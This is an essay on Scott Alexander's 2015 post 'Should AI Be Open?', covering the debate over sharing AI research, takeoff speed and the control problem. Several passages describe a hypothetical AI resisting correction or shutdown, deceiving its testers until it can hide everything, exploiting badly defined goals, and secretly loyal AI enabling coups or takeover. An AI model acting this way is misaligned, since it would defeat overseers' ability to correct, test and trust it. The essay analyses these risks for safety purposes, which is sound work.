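# Scott Alexander's "Should AI Be Open?" (2015): the argument against openly shared AI, and what became of it

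## December 2015: OpenAI's case for sharing AI, and the post's answer

*Should AI Be Open?* is an essay that the American psychiatrist Scott Alexander published on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 17 December 2015. He was replying to the founders of OpenAI, who had announced their new research laboratory six days earlier and promised to share its work. Alexander thought this was a mistake. He argued that if AI could go quickly from weak to superhuman, and was hard to control, sharing the designs would let the most careless builder in the world decide the outcome.

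Alexander had started the blog in 2013. It had a following in Silicon Valley and among the rationalists, a mostly online community with a long-standing interest in the dangers of AI.

Openness, in this argument, means sharing AI work, which can include research findings, code, data or trained models, with anyone who wants it. Alexander mostly had findings and designs in mind. The usual form today, which his essay has no word for, is the open-weight model, a trained model whose numerical parameters anyone can download and run.

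Most of his other ideas came from *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental work. Bostrom argued that one would probably follow soon after the first machine of roughly human ability. He also thought it would be very hard to control, since almost any final goal gives a capable agent reason to protect itself, gather resources and resist people who try to switch it off. The control problem is how to make a very capable AI do what its makers meant and accept their correction.

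The time available to solve the problem depends on the speed of the takeoff. In a hard takeoff, AI goes from weak to superhuman in days to months, which leaves little time to test it or react. In a slow takeoff, it climbs gradually through the human level, with many AIs of similar ability along the way. Alexander took a hard takeoff seriously, partly because human intelligence seems to have emerged late and quickly.

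### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI (2015) announced itself on 11 December as a non-profit company that would develop AI to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to make money. Its co-chairs were Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. They and other backers, including Peter Thiel, Reid Hoffman and Amazon Web Services, committed $1 billion, though the company expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Its written promise to share was fairly weak. OpenAI would share any patents, but it promised only to encourage its researchers "strongly" to publish papers, blog posts or code.

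The founders also seem to have accepted in principle that safety might limit sharing. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, reproduced the announcement on the day it was made. In that copy, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) has the same wording a day later. OpenAI's page now ends the phrase at "as possible". Alexander also quoted it without "safely", and it is unclear whether OpenAI had already dropped the word by 17 December or he cut it himself. YC Research's *Introducing YC AI*, an undated draft of what looks like the same announcement, includes "an exception for safety". The founders did not say who would judge what was safe, or at what stage.

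Musk and Altman explained their reasoning in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Alexander quoted at length. Musk said there were two schools of thought, one favoring many AIs and the other a small number. "We think probably many is good," he said. Altman feared that one company, such as Google, would control a single entity vastly more powerful than any human. He expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, but said it would be open source: "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." People who adapted it would not have to share their adaptations.

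Levy asked whether sharing AI would help a Dr. Evil. Musk said they had debated that quite a bit. Altman argued that just as most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor. If there were only one supreme AI and it went wrong or fell into Dr. Evil's hands, nothing could counteract it. Musk likewise said the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI", a line Bostrom later quoted in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017).

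Bostrom's paper distinguishes the control problem from what he calls the political problem of getting whoever commands a very powerful AI to use it for the common good. Musk and Altman were mostly answering the political problem, although Altman did mention a single AI that "goes off the rails", and OpenAI's announcement conceded that AI could do great damage if "built or used incorrectly". Altman proposed the same remedy for a runaway AI as for Dr. Evil, which was more AIs. Bostrom doubted that this would work. If many labs build on the same shared code, their AIs may all have the same flaw.

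### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Alexander began with a fable about a home-made nuclear bomb, then objected to the word "use". He complained that both sides of the interview talked about who would use a superintelligence "as if it were a microwave". If a Dr. Evil had a superintelligence, he joked, we should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because having anyone able to steer the first one would be far better than we have any right to expect. Behind the joke is a serious claim that a superintelligence under bad control is less dreadful than one under no control. Alexander relies on this claim later when he weighs the benefits of sharing, but someone who fears tyranny more than accident will not accept it.

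Alexander replaced Dr. Evil with two other builders. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, so he will test and adjust his AI until he is confident it is safe. (The name refers to I. J. Good, a mathematician who wrote in the 1960s about machines that would outthink us.) Dr. Amoral need not wish anybody harm, but he does not worry about this danger and wants to finish first.

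Skipping the tests is quicker, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander wrote that the hope had always been for an unfair race, in which the ablest researchers would see the stakes and join Dr. Good, giving his team time to spare for testing. Publication takes that time away. If Dr. Good's team discovers the basic principles of AI and puts them on the internet, but holds off from building a superintelligence until it has done the safety work, Dr. Amoral can download the findings and build one without waiting. Sharing therefore lets "the most careless person in the world" set the pace, since everyone can run the latest designs at full power and that person will do so first.

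To take invented numbers, suppose Dr. Good has a working design at month 12 and needs 24 months to test it, while Dr. Amoral, working alone, would need until month 40. If Dr. Good keeps the design secret, he finishes testing at month 36, four months ahead of Dr. Amoral. If he publishes it at month 12, Dr. Amoral takes a month to set it up and runs it at month 13, 23 months before the tests are complete. Dr. Good finishes first only if his lead at month 12 is longer than his testing time. Secrecy gives him a lead of 28 months, and publication cuts it to one month.

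But secrecy gives him only narrow protection. If the tests had taken 29 months, he would have finished at month 41 and lost anyway.

Bostrom made much the same argument in 2017, more soberly. Suppose the last piece of safety work can't begin until the rest of the AI is running, and then takes six months. In a close race, a team can do that work only by giving up its lead, and if enough competitors are near the front, at least one will probably go ahead without it. But Bostrom added that if advanced AI is still far off, findings a lab releases now would have spread by the final stage anyway, so releasing them does little harm. That qualification matters for OpenAI in 2015, which had nothing like the complete design Dr. Good publishes in the illustration, about the worst thing he could publish. A lab could share early and stop later, but Bostrom noted that it would then have made no credible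 promise to share advanced AI, and that promise was one of the main reasons for openness.

Alexander presented sharing as a trade-off. If AI advances slowly and its makers can control it easily, sharing stops anyone from gaining too much power by having the only AI, but in a hard takeoff where AI is difficult to control, sharing lets Dr. Amoral determine the outcome. The versions of the essay differ in how sure he was about which case we face. In the first text, which survives as the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), he wrote that he thought AIs would become superhuman "very quickly, very dangerously", and in a way that was very hard to control without preparation. In the revised text on his blog, he only asks what follows if progress is not slow and control is not easy. The revised version is easier to defend, but its argument depends on claims about takeoff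 and control that he still had to support.

### Computing power and data

Dr. Amoral needs hardware as well as plans. Alexander has him put the plans "in his supercomputer", which assumes that he already owns one. Suppose instead that hardware is scarce, and that Dr. Amoral starts looking for it when the design is published at month 12 and takes 30 months to acquire it. He then runs the AI at month 42, six months after Dr. Good has finished testing, so publication does no harm.

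Hibbard (2016) gave roughly this reply three months later in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, was campaigning for open-source AI and against large secret projects. He believed that the first human-level AI would need computing power that only a few institutions had. He thought the resources such a project consumed and its dealings with the outside world would make it hard to hide. He conceded that open source might well help a Dr. Amoral develop a secret system, but said governments could find it and stop it, provided that public opinion pushed them to.

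The scarcity of hardware would stop an amateur who downloads the design, but it is much less of an obstacle to a Dr. Amoral who already works at one of the few institutions with the machines. It also doesn't help if he prepares, because computers are general-purpose and he can order them without waiting for a design. If he had begun buying hardware at month 0, he would have had it at month 30 and could have run Dr. Good's published design immediately, six months before the tests ended. Hibbard therefore has to rely mainly on detection and on governments willing to act on it.

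Hibbard had a better question, which was how we know that Dr. Good is good. Alexander's story assumes that we can tell the two doctors apart. Hibbard pointed to Volkswagen, which could misdescribe what its emissions software did because the code was a trade secret. A secretive AI lab could likewise call itself careful, and nobody outside could check. The objection seems fair, but it supports openness about aims, uses and safety tests more than openness about designs. Bostrom thought a lab might be open about one without the other, and he called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" as long as it did not spill over too much into other kinds of openness.

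Three days before Alexander's post, Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning, raised a related difficulty in The Guardian, in *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing* (2015). A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from data, so Lawrence compared an algorithm to a recipe, because someone still has to provide the eggs, the flour and the oven. He wrote that the ideas behind the current progress had all come out of universities, and that a lack of data and large computing facilities had held them back. Google and Facebook could probably give their recipes away without losing much, because the companies' real value lay in their users' data.

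Lawrence wanted more sharing, because he thought free code alone would not bring AI to everyone. But that premise also weakens Alexander's fear, since it would mean that code alone is not enough for Dr. Amoral either.

The effect of sharing depends on what a lab releases. Someone who downloads findings and code must still find the data and computing power to train a model. An open-weight model is already trained, so the downloader needs only enough hardware to run it. Bostrom expected that sharing even code alone would bring more builders close to the frontier, with computing power and data as the main remaining differences between them.

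### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already modeled an AI race mathematically without assuming fixed characters like those of Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. In the model, several teams with similar motives compete. Chance gives each team a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and the team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. It then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

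A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its own safety level, under three assumptions about what the teams know. For two teams and μ = 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

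| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

"Racing to the Precipice", a 2013 paper that models teams competing to build the first AI, reports a surprising result: the risk of disaster is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is behind has reason to skip safety precautions to catch up, and a leader who can see a rival close behind has reason to skip them to stay ahead.

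"Information" here means knowledge of how capable the teams are, not access to one another's designs, so the model is not a direct test of Alexander's claim. The case in which everyone's capability is public is still relevant to it. Call the gap in capability between the leader and the second team Δ, and the leader's safety level s. The second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, and winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e. Above that level, the second team would rather cut its safety and overtake, so the leader sets its own safety no higher than Δ/e.

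At full enmity, a gap of 0.5 allows the leader a safety level of 0.5. A gap of 0.1 allows only 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. If publishing designs brings the second team closer, as seems likely, the pressure makes even a well-meaning leader like Dr. Good drop precautions it would otherwise have taken.

However, Armstrong and colleagues also list "sharing technologies or discoveries" among the ways to build trust between teams, and in their model lower enmity always lowers the risk. By the formula, sharing makes the leader safer only if it reduces e by a larger proportion than it reduces Δ. They estimate neither reduction, and it is hard to see how anyone in 2015 could have.

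### "An act of desperation"

Alexander ended the essay puzzled by the people involved in OpenAI. Musk had called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and others in the project had read Bostrom and worried about the same things. Before OpenAI existed, Altman had published a two-part blog post, *Machine intelligence* (2015), whose first part was about why machine intelligence "is something we should be afraid of". Alexander's biggest hope was that the founders were smarter than he was and knew something he did not. Failing that, he hoped they had made a simple error and would correct it.

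He feared that neither was true. From talking to some people in the field, he had the impression that competition was heating up, that "various Dr. Amorals" were moving faster than anyone had expected, and that a careful team could no longer match their pace and stay careful. So OpenAI looked to him "more like an act of desperation." He saw it as a Dr. Good who needed a risky gamble to get ahead, and who hoped that openness would win him the help of academics and open-source programmers and leave room for at least some safety research.

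The evidence for this is thin, since it rests on his impression from conversations with people he does not name. But if he was right, it changes his own argument more than he acknowledged. The case against publishing assumed that Dr. Good had a lead to lose. If Dr. Amoral would finish unaided at month 30 instead of month 40, he beats Dr. Good, who finishes at month 36, whether or not anyone publishes. Secrecy alone would no longer keep Dr. Good ahead, and a gamble on outside help starts to look reasonable. Even so, publishing a design at month 12 would let Dr. Amoral run it at month 13 rather than month 30, which would remove 17 months in which somebody might have made progress on control.

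Alexander said he would not question the strategy of people better informed than he was. He hoped that they would not skimp on safety research and that they had "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly". The founders' private emails later gave some evidence on that point. "I'm terrified that it's come to this," he wrote in the first version, later changing "terrified" to "scared". He feared that humanity might blunder into extinction because people could not cooperate.

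## Why the post expected AI to advance suddenly and resist control

Alexander's fear of extinction depended on the claims that there might be a hard takeoff and that a superhuman AI would be very hard to control. He referred readers to *Superintelligence* for the full arguments. His own versions are short, and some have held up much better than others.

### Cows, chimps and humans

Alexander explained a hard takeoff with an example. On 1 January you have a toy AI as smart as a cow. By 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved conjecture about prime numbers, and started building a ring around the sun.

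Alexander's first reason for expecting a sudden advance was that "it's happened before". He wrote that evolution took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but that getting from spears to nuclear weapons took only a few tens of thousands of years.

He also imagined a "zoological IQ" that scores each animal by the evolutionary work its brain required. Nematode worms get 1, cows 90, chimps 99, *Homo erectus* 99.9 and modern humans 100. If AI researchers climbed this scale by one point a month, they would need more than seven years to get from worm to cow and nine months to get from cow to chimp, but only one month to get from chimp to human. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans would take three days. The AI would have very little practical effect for about eight years, and then nearly all of its effects would appear at once.

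Alexander made these scores up, and they are relevant to AI only if researchers find each step about as hard as evolution did. His comparison of spears and bombs is also largely a measure of culture, because people made most of that progress with much the same brains, by building on what earlier generations had learned. An AI might accumulate knowledge far faster than we did, but that needs a separate argument.

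Alexander's second reason was that greater intelligence may not need new ideas. He wrote that breeding people for intelligence over a few generations would make their descendants smarter without anyone designing a new part of the brain. He thought that physical trade-offs limit human intelligence. For instance, a bigger brain has to fit through the birth canal, and faster-growing neurons might cause cancer. Computers have neither problem, so once researchers discovered the principles behind a cow-level AI, they might reach human level just by setting the number of simulated neurons to 100 billion, and superintelligence by adding another zero.

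He compared this to vehicles. Inventors took from Mesopotamia to 19th-century Britain to build one as fast as a human, and only four more years to build one twice as fast. That is a good reason to doubt that machines will stall at human level. But doubling a speed in four years is much less sudden than going from a cow's intelligence to superintelligence in a month.

Gbdub, a commenter on the post, replied that if size were all that mattered, we would hear more about the "Blue Whale Space Program". Gbdub argued that even a tiny dog is smarter than a cow, and that adding neurons to a cow might just produce a very smart cow. Alexander had allowed for some design work before the scaling starts, but he lacked a reason to think this work would be finished by the time AI was as intelligent as a cow.

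Scaling has since done more for AI than Gbdub's objection would suggest, though with uneven returns. Alexander described this pattern in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), his account of a debate between two researchers. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. He pointed out that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimps, and again between chimps and humans. The first increase changed little, while the second let humans take over the planet. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. Yudkowsky worried that most such increases would bring modest improvements but one would be like the step from chimp to human, and that we couldn't tell which from the parameter count alone.

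### Was evolution even selecting for this?

The other researcher was Paul Christiano, who had answered the chimp argument in 2018. He said evolution had not selected chimps for technology, science or the ability to pass on knowledge. Those abilities are enormously useful to a group but help the individual who has them much less, so natural selection largely neglected them. That left room for a few simple changes to have a huge effect later. But AI developers select for usefulness all the time. If a simple change would make their product ten times better, they will probably make it, so large neglected gains should not build up.

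Alexander compared chimps to a company that designs brilliant products for years but has no sales department. When the boss opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because the company had overlooked something obvious.

Christiano therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, so even his "slow" takeoff would be much faster than current growth. He gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

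In an exchange with Christiano published in 2021, Yudkowsky replied that humans evolved to chip handaxes and outwit each other, yet the same brains could also build nuclear plants. Natural selection produced those brains by adding fairly few genes to something like a chimp. Small changes can therefore bring very wide abilities, even if nothing was selecting for them. He granted that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim for general ability. His reply shows that a sudden jump is possible, but it is much weaker evidence that AI development will include one.

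Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, thought Christiano's answer had received too little scrutiny. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo (2020) broke it into two questions. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes could make chimps or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs.

Ngo suggested that culture may be of little use to animals, such as chimps, that copy each other badly. If each attempt to copy a skill has a 90% chance of success, the skill lasts for an average of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 attempts, counting the one that fails. At 95%, it lasts for 20, so a small improvement in copying doubles the time a skill has to spread and improve. If this explains the human leap, the leap did not happen because evolution had neglected something, and developers who aim for usefulness from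 the start could still run into a similar one.

Ngo pointed out that AI researchers have overlooked big ideas before. The field dismissed neural networks, for example, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in their book *Perceptrons*. Such an oversight could matter more when computing power is growing quickly, because an idea that would have brought a modest gain on old machines may bring a huge one on new ones. Developers also rely on automated training that they do not fully understand. They may be unable to specify the abilities they want, and so make some of evolution's mistakes.

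If the answers to Ngo's two questions were independent, his estimates would imply only a 15% chance that both are yes. But he called the estimates very rough, and writing the piece moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He also noted that people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, so its economic value may grow smoothly even if its abilities do not. His point about neglected ideas seems the most damaging to Christiano's argument, since it doesn't depend on a theory about chimps.

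### Google Maps and the control problem

Alexander began his explanation of why nobody might be able to "use" a superintelligence with the programmers' complaint that computers do what you tell them instead of what you meant. His example was Google Maps, which had a fairly simple task. Google's engineers had worked on it for years and tens of millions of people used it every day, yet it still occasionally told people to drive off a cliff or walk across an ocean.

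When that happens, Google patches the program. Alexander thought a much more capable AI might prevent its makers from doing the same, even if it understood that they had made a mistake. Suppose aliens landed and told us that they had created us, that we were supposed to eat our children, and that we should line up to have the missing gene inserted. We would fight them even if we believed every word, because the explanation would not make us want to eat our children. An AI with a mistaken goal could resist correction for the same reason, and if it was more powerful than us, it might win.

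Alexander expected computers to resist control even more strongly than people do, because he thought they were naturally "oriented toward specific goals". Whether they are depends on how developers build them, and he offered little evidence about how developers would build the first very capable ones.

Michael Watts, another commenter, asked why a superintelligence would be worse than a human at working out what people mean. His colleagues had once wanted a subject line that would get many people to open an email, and he suggested "your credit card information may have been stolen". Everyone laughed because they all understood the unstated requirement. The commenter Butler replied that the AI might understand perfectly well and not care.

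Vox Imperatoris, also in the comments, explained how that could happen. An AI that understands us is too complicated to write directly, so developers must build it up from simpler versions that don't. Those versions need goals, and the later, smarter versions may keep the goals as written. This argument is better than the one about Google Maps because it still works if the finished AI understands us completely.

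### Can you test a cow?

Alexander thought people should test AI while it is weak, but he doubted that the results would hold once it became superhuman, since "superhumans have a lot more ways to cause trouble than cows do".

A commenter called Daniel thought the control problem was a reason for openness. He said it amounts to whether bugs get worse as programs get smarter, which we can test. If AI is now about as smart as a flatworm, and OpenAI shows that AI as smart as a rat is full of unexpected bugs, everyone will have good evidence for regulating the whole field, including private companies. If OpenAI finds a safe way to design AI and an unsafe one, it can publish that too, so that governments can require everyone to use the safe one.

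Alexander replied with the example of contraception. Evolution gave animals an urge to have sex because it led to offspring, and this worked for flatworms, rats, cows and monkeys. It worked less well once humans became smart enough to invent contraceptives. Nobody could have found this flaw by studying rats, because rats cannot invent contraceptives. He suspected that many failures of AI control would likewise appear only once an AI could invent new things.

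Daniel partly accepted this, and added that an AI as smart as a human could deceive the people testing it. But he pointed out that existing programs exploited badly defined goals, including one that had won a war game by destroying its own ships. So weak AI can reveal this kind of failure, even if it cannot show how bad it will become.

People also have to draw the right lesson from the bugs they find. Contrary to Daniel's hope, a commenter called Dirdle expected that each time somebody patched a bug in a flatworm-level or rat-level AI, the public would count it as a success and conclude that regulation was unnecessary. Yudkowsky later added that an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to behave well until it can hide everything, so we may learn little from good behaviour in tests about what it will do later.

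Daniel's proposal still seems right, though limited. It is a strong case for publishing the results of safety tests, and Alexander could have accepted most of it because those results need not include the design.

### If only one of the claims is true

Control is harder if the takeoff is fast. If AI takes years to go from cow level to human level, researchers can test every version and fix the problems they find. If it takes one month, they have to do almost all of that work on a cow-level AI, and if they have shared the program, Dr. Amoral can run it before they finish.

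If AI advances suddenly but turns out to be easy to control, the danger of an accident mostly disappears. However, whoever is first to run the AI then commands an obedient superintelligence. Alexander conceded that in that case "we actually do have to worry about Dr. Evil", and he considered this another reason not to share the research. His opposition to openness therefore didn't depend on AI being hard to control.

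His argument weakens more if control is hard but the takeoff is slow. A careless builder could still run any shared design, but the first accidents should be smaller, and other people would have time to respond and could learn from published findings. Part of his objection still applies, because nobody can recall a published design. Somebody could run an old version, without the later safety fixes, on much better hardware.

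### Alexander changes his mind about the speed

Alexander later wrote in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano had convinced him not to put too much weight on the chimp analogy, the first argument for a hard takeoff in his 2015 post.

By then the debate had moved to AI that helps build better AI, which the 2015 post hardly discussed. Yudkowsky expected a threshold like the one in a nuclear reactor, where a tiny increase in the rate at which neutrons multiply turns a reaction that dies out into one that runs away. Christiano expected AI that was mediocre at improving itself to come well before AI that was great at it. Alexander mostly agreed with Christiano. Programming assistants were already making AI research slightly faster, and he saw no particular evidence for a long stretch of little progress followed by a sudden jump.

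Alexander ended by declaring the winner "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally", based on how the debate had moved other people. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Christiano's version of a slow takeoff a 69% chance, about four points less than before the debate. Alexander himself advised preparing for both a slow and a fast takeoff.

In 2023 Alexander decided that "slow" had been the wrong word. He called his summary of a model by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, "penance" for having used it. Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. In his model, progress accelerates because AI does AI research. Training an advanced AI takes so much more computing power than running it that a lab able to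 train one could then run perhaps 100 million copies. Alexander compared this acceleration to skiing down Mount Everest, which would be terrifying even though the slope is continuous.

Two years later he helped write a faster scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. This is close to the hard takeoff in the 2015 post, except that it follows years of obvious progress. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later stressed that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

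AI progress appears to have moved closer to the pace forecast in the AI 2027 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised that to about 75%. METR, which evaluates AI models, then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for most of the increase. The estimate is uncertain, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's estimate that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. These forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down.

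Christiano has become more worried too. In a comment on the post *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, though he put the most abrupt scenarios below 10%. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano predicted in November 2026 that progress would be very rapid, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. An AI that speeds up AI research can produce this kind of takeoff without any sudden leap in design, so this does not prove the chimp argument right. But Alexander's worry about time now looks much stronger than the reasons he first gave for it.

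### The two texts, and the Riemann hypothesis

The comments under the post show that Alexander softened his wording about takeoff and control, which was originally more confident. The first commenter, MawBTS, quotes a sentence about H. G. Wells that now appears only in the Future of Life Institute's copy.

Another commenter, "mister k", quoted the words "Most of the people thinking about AI risk believe", which Alexander had used to support his claim that we might be unable to control powerful AIs. The commenter compared this to citing Bible scholars as evidence that Christ was divine, since people who already believe something are more likely to devote their careers to it. The phrase is missing from the revised text, perhaps because of this complaint. But Alexander made another claim stronger. He had first written that a hard takeoff made OpenAI's strategy look "a lot more problematic",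 and he changed this to say that the strategy "stops being useful".

The comments may also show who removed "safely" from OpenAI's promise to distribute AI widely. James Babcock wrote that somebody had silently edited OpenAI's announcement two days after it appeared. If he was right, Alexander quoted the wording as it stood on 17 December.

Alexander also changed his example of a hard takeoff. In the first text, the AI that was as smart as a cow in January has "solved P = NP" by February. P versus NP is the unsolved question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. In the revised text, the AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis instead. Alexander may have taken this example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which an AI told to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware.

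On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the hypothesis. He released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that it was valid (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Yudkowsky called the problem "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

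The proof came after years of publicly visible progress rather than a one-month leap. In the first text, Alexander described his cow-level AI as one that could identify certain objects in pictures and navigate a complex environment. Programs could already identify objects in pictures in 2015, about eleven years before the proof. In the six months before the proof, OpenAI announced AI solutions to a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős and to the Navier–Stokes problem, then released 706 further results at once.

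The proof also doesn't show that AI is now superhuman at everything. Williams points out that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. Alpöge also played a large part in the proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided the search and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A mathematician working without AI had already shared a rival 900-page draft with colleagues, who are still checking it, so the problem may have been within human reach.

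Later progress may not be gradual, though. In his 2022 essay Alexander imagined an AI whose IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper. When it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society, although the rate of growth has not changed. Something similar seems to have happened in mathematics, where forecasters had seen years of steady progress and were still surprised. After the Navier–Stokes result, Williams writes, a panel of skilled forecasters gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, the famous set that includes Navier–Stokes, by the end of the year.

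## What sharing might prevent, and the comparison with nuclear weapons

Alexander conceded on Slate Star Codex that OpenAI's model "makes the most sense" in a slow takeoff, where we could adjust AIs until they cooperated with us but would have to worry about who controlled them. But he could not tell what future the founders were trying to prevent. He considered five possibilities and thought none of them bad enough to justify risking extinction.

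### Five harms, and Alexander's answers

Sharing AI might prevent one company from dominating the technology after everyone has come to depend on it. Alexander replied that Microsoft had once dominated computing with Windows, and people were terrified that it would take over the internet. Then Apple and Google outcompeted Microsoft. He added that anyone who disliked Windows could use Linux, which is free and open source, and that pirates put each new version of Windows online.

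AI might also make the rich richer and the poor poorer. Alexander found this an odd worry about software, which costs almost nothing to copy. Google Search is free, and Windows comes with the computer. Rich people might get premium AIs, but he thought that was far less serious than the likely destruction of the human race.

Both answers rely on openness more than he seems to have noticed. People who dislike Windows can use Linux instead because programmers share it, and if nobody shared advanced AI, there might be no equivalent.

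The comparison with ordinary software is also less convincing now, because running an advanced AI costs far more than copying it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect AI agents to turn capital into labour, so that a country's economic power will depend partly on how many AI chips it has. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded a company that supplies AI training data.) Someone who can afford to run a million AI workers has a much bigger advantage than someone who buys the premium version of a product. Sharing the model would not solve this, since poor people would still lack the chips. Bostrom thought free AI software might reduce inequality somewhat if people had the hardware and skill to use it.

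Alexander expected the government to break up or regulate any company that used AI to become too powerful. He joked that the United States government, whatever its faults, does pass complicated regulations.

Someone with an AI might become stronger than the government. Alexander reasoned that a government would probably act once it noticed somebody a quarter as powerful as it was, so the AI's owner could win only by overtaking the US military before anyone had time to respond. That would require a hard takeoff with an obedient AI, the case in which he thought sharing would arm Dr. Evil.

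Finally, a company might build such an AI in secret. Alexander called this "sort of scary" but far less bad than extinction. He asked whether Larry Page, Google's co-founder, would be a worse ruler than the ones we have, especially with a superintelligence to help him and plenty for everyone. He admitted he would prefer constitutional government.

This last answer depends on how bad a permanent tyranny would be. Suppose that sharing AI raises the chance of extinction by x and lowers the chance of permanent tyranny by y, and that such a tyranny is t times as bad as extinction. Sharing is then worthwhile only if t × y is greater than x. If tyranny is a tenth as bad as extinction and sharing makes it 20 percentage points less likely, sharing can add up to 2 points to the risk of extinction before it does more harm than good. If tyranny is half as bad as extinction, the limit is 10 points. Alexander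 treated t as very small, partly because he imagined a fairly nice tyrant.

### Coups that need hardly any people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar took the danger much more seriously in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). (Tom Davidson also built the takeoff model that Alexander summarised in 2023.) Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers who will obey and officials who will keep working, and those people can refuse. Sufficiently capable AI could do their jobs, which might let a small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy.

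They describe several ways this could happen. A head of government could replace human staff and soldiers with AIs loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into military robots, which would pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. Or a few insiders could keep exclusive access to an AI with superhuman skill at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design, and use it to gain power until they were ready.

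This is a serious problem for Alexander's answers about government. He expected the state to restrain an ambitious company, but the person plotting the coup may be running the state. Plotters with secretly loyal robots also wouldn't need to build a force a quarter as strong as the army, because they would be using the army itself. Such a coup could happen without a one-month takeoff, as long as the armed forces had come to depend on AI.

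Alexander also weighed tyranny against extinction as if they were separate risks. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that a coup attempt would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and couldn't easily have people check it. If that is right, preventing coups also reduces the risk Alexander cared about most.

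Sharing helps when the danger is that a few insiders have the only powerful AI, but it doesn't follow that labs should publish everything. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful AI with several stakeholders, not with everyone. They also want rules against misuse and audits for secret loyalties, and they want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Publishing a model would do little to stop a president with an army of loyal machines, because downloading the model would not give citizens the machines.

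Public release has one advantage over these checks. A coup leader can shut a court or an audit office but cannot delete every copy of a released model. Even so, the danger of coups seems a much better argument for audits and divided control than for public release, which would also give Dr. Amoral the designs.

### Opening some things and closing others

Bostrom's paper on openness, first released as a technical report in 2016, separates the effects of sharing by how soon they arrive. In the short term, sharing existing work lets more people use it at little cost. He thought this effect was good but minor, since so much AI research was already public.

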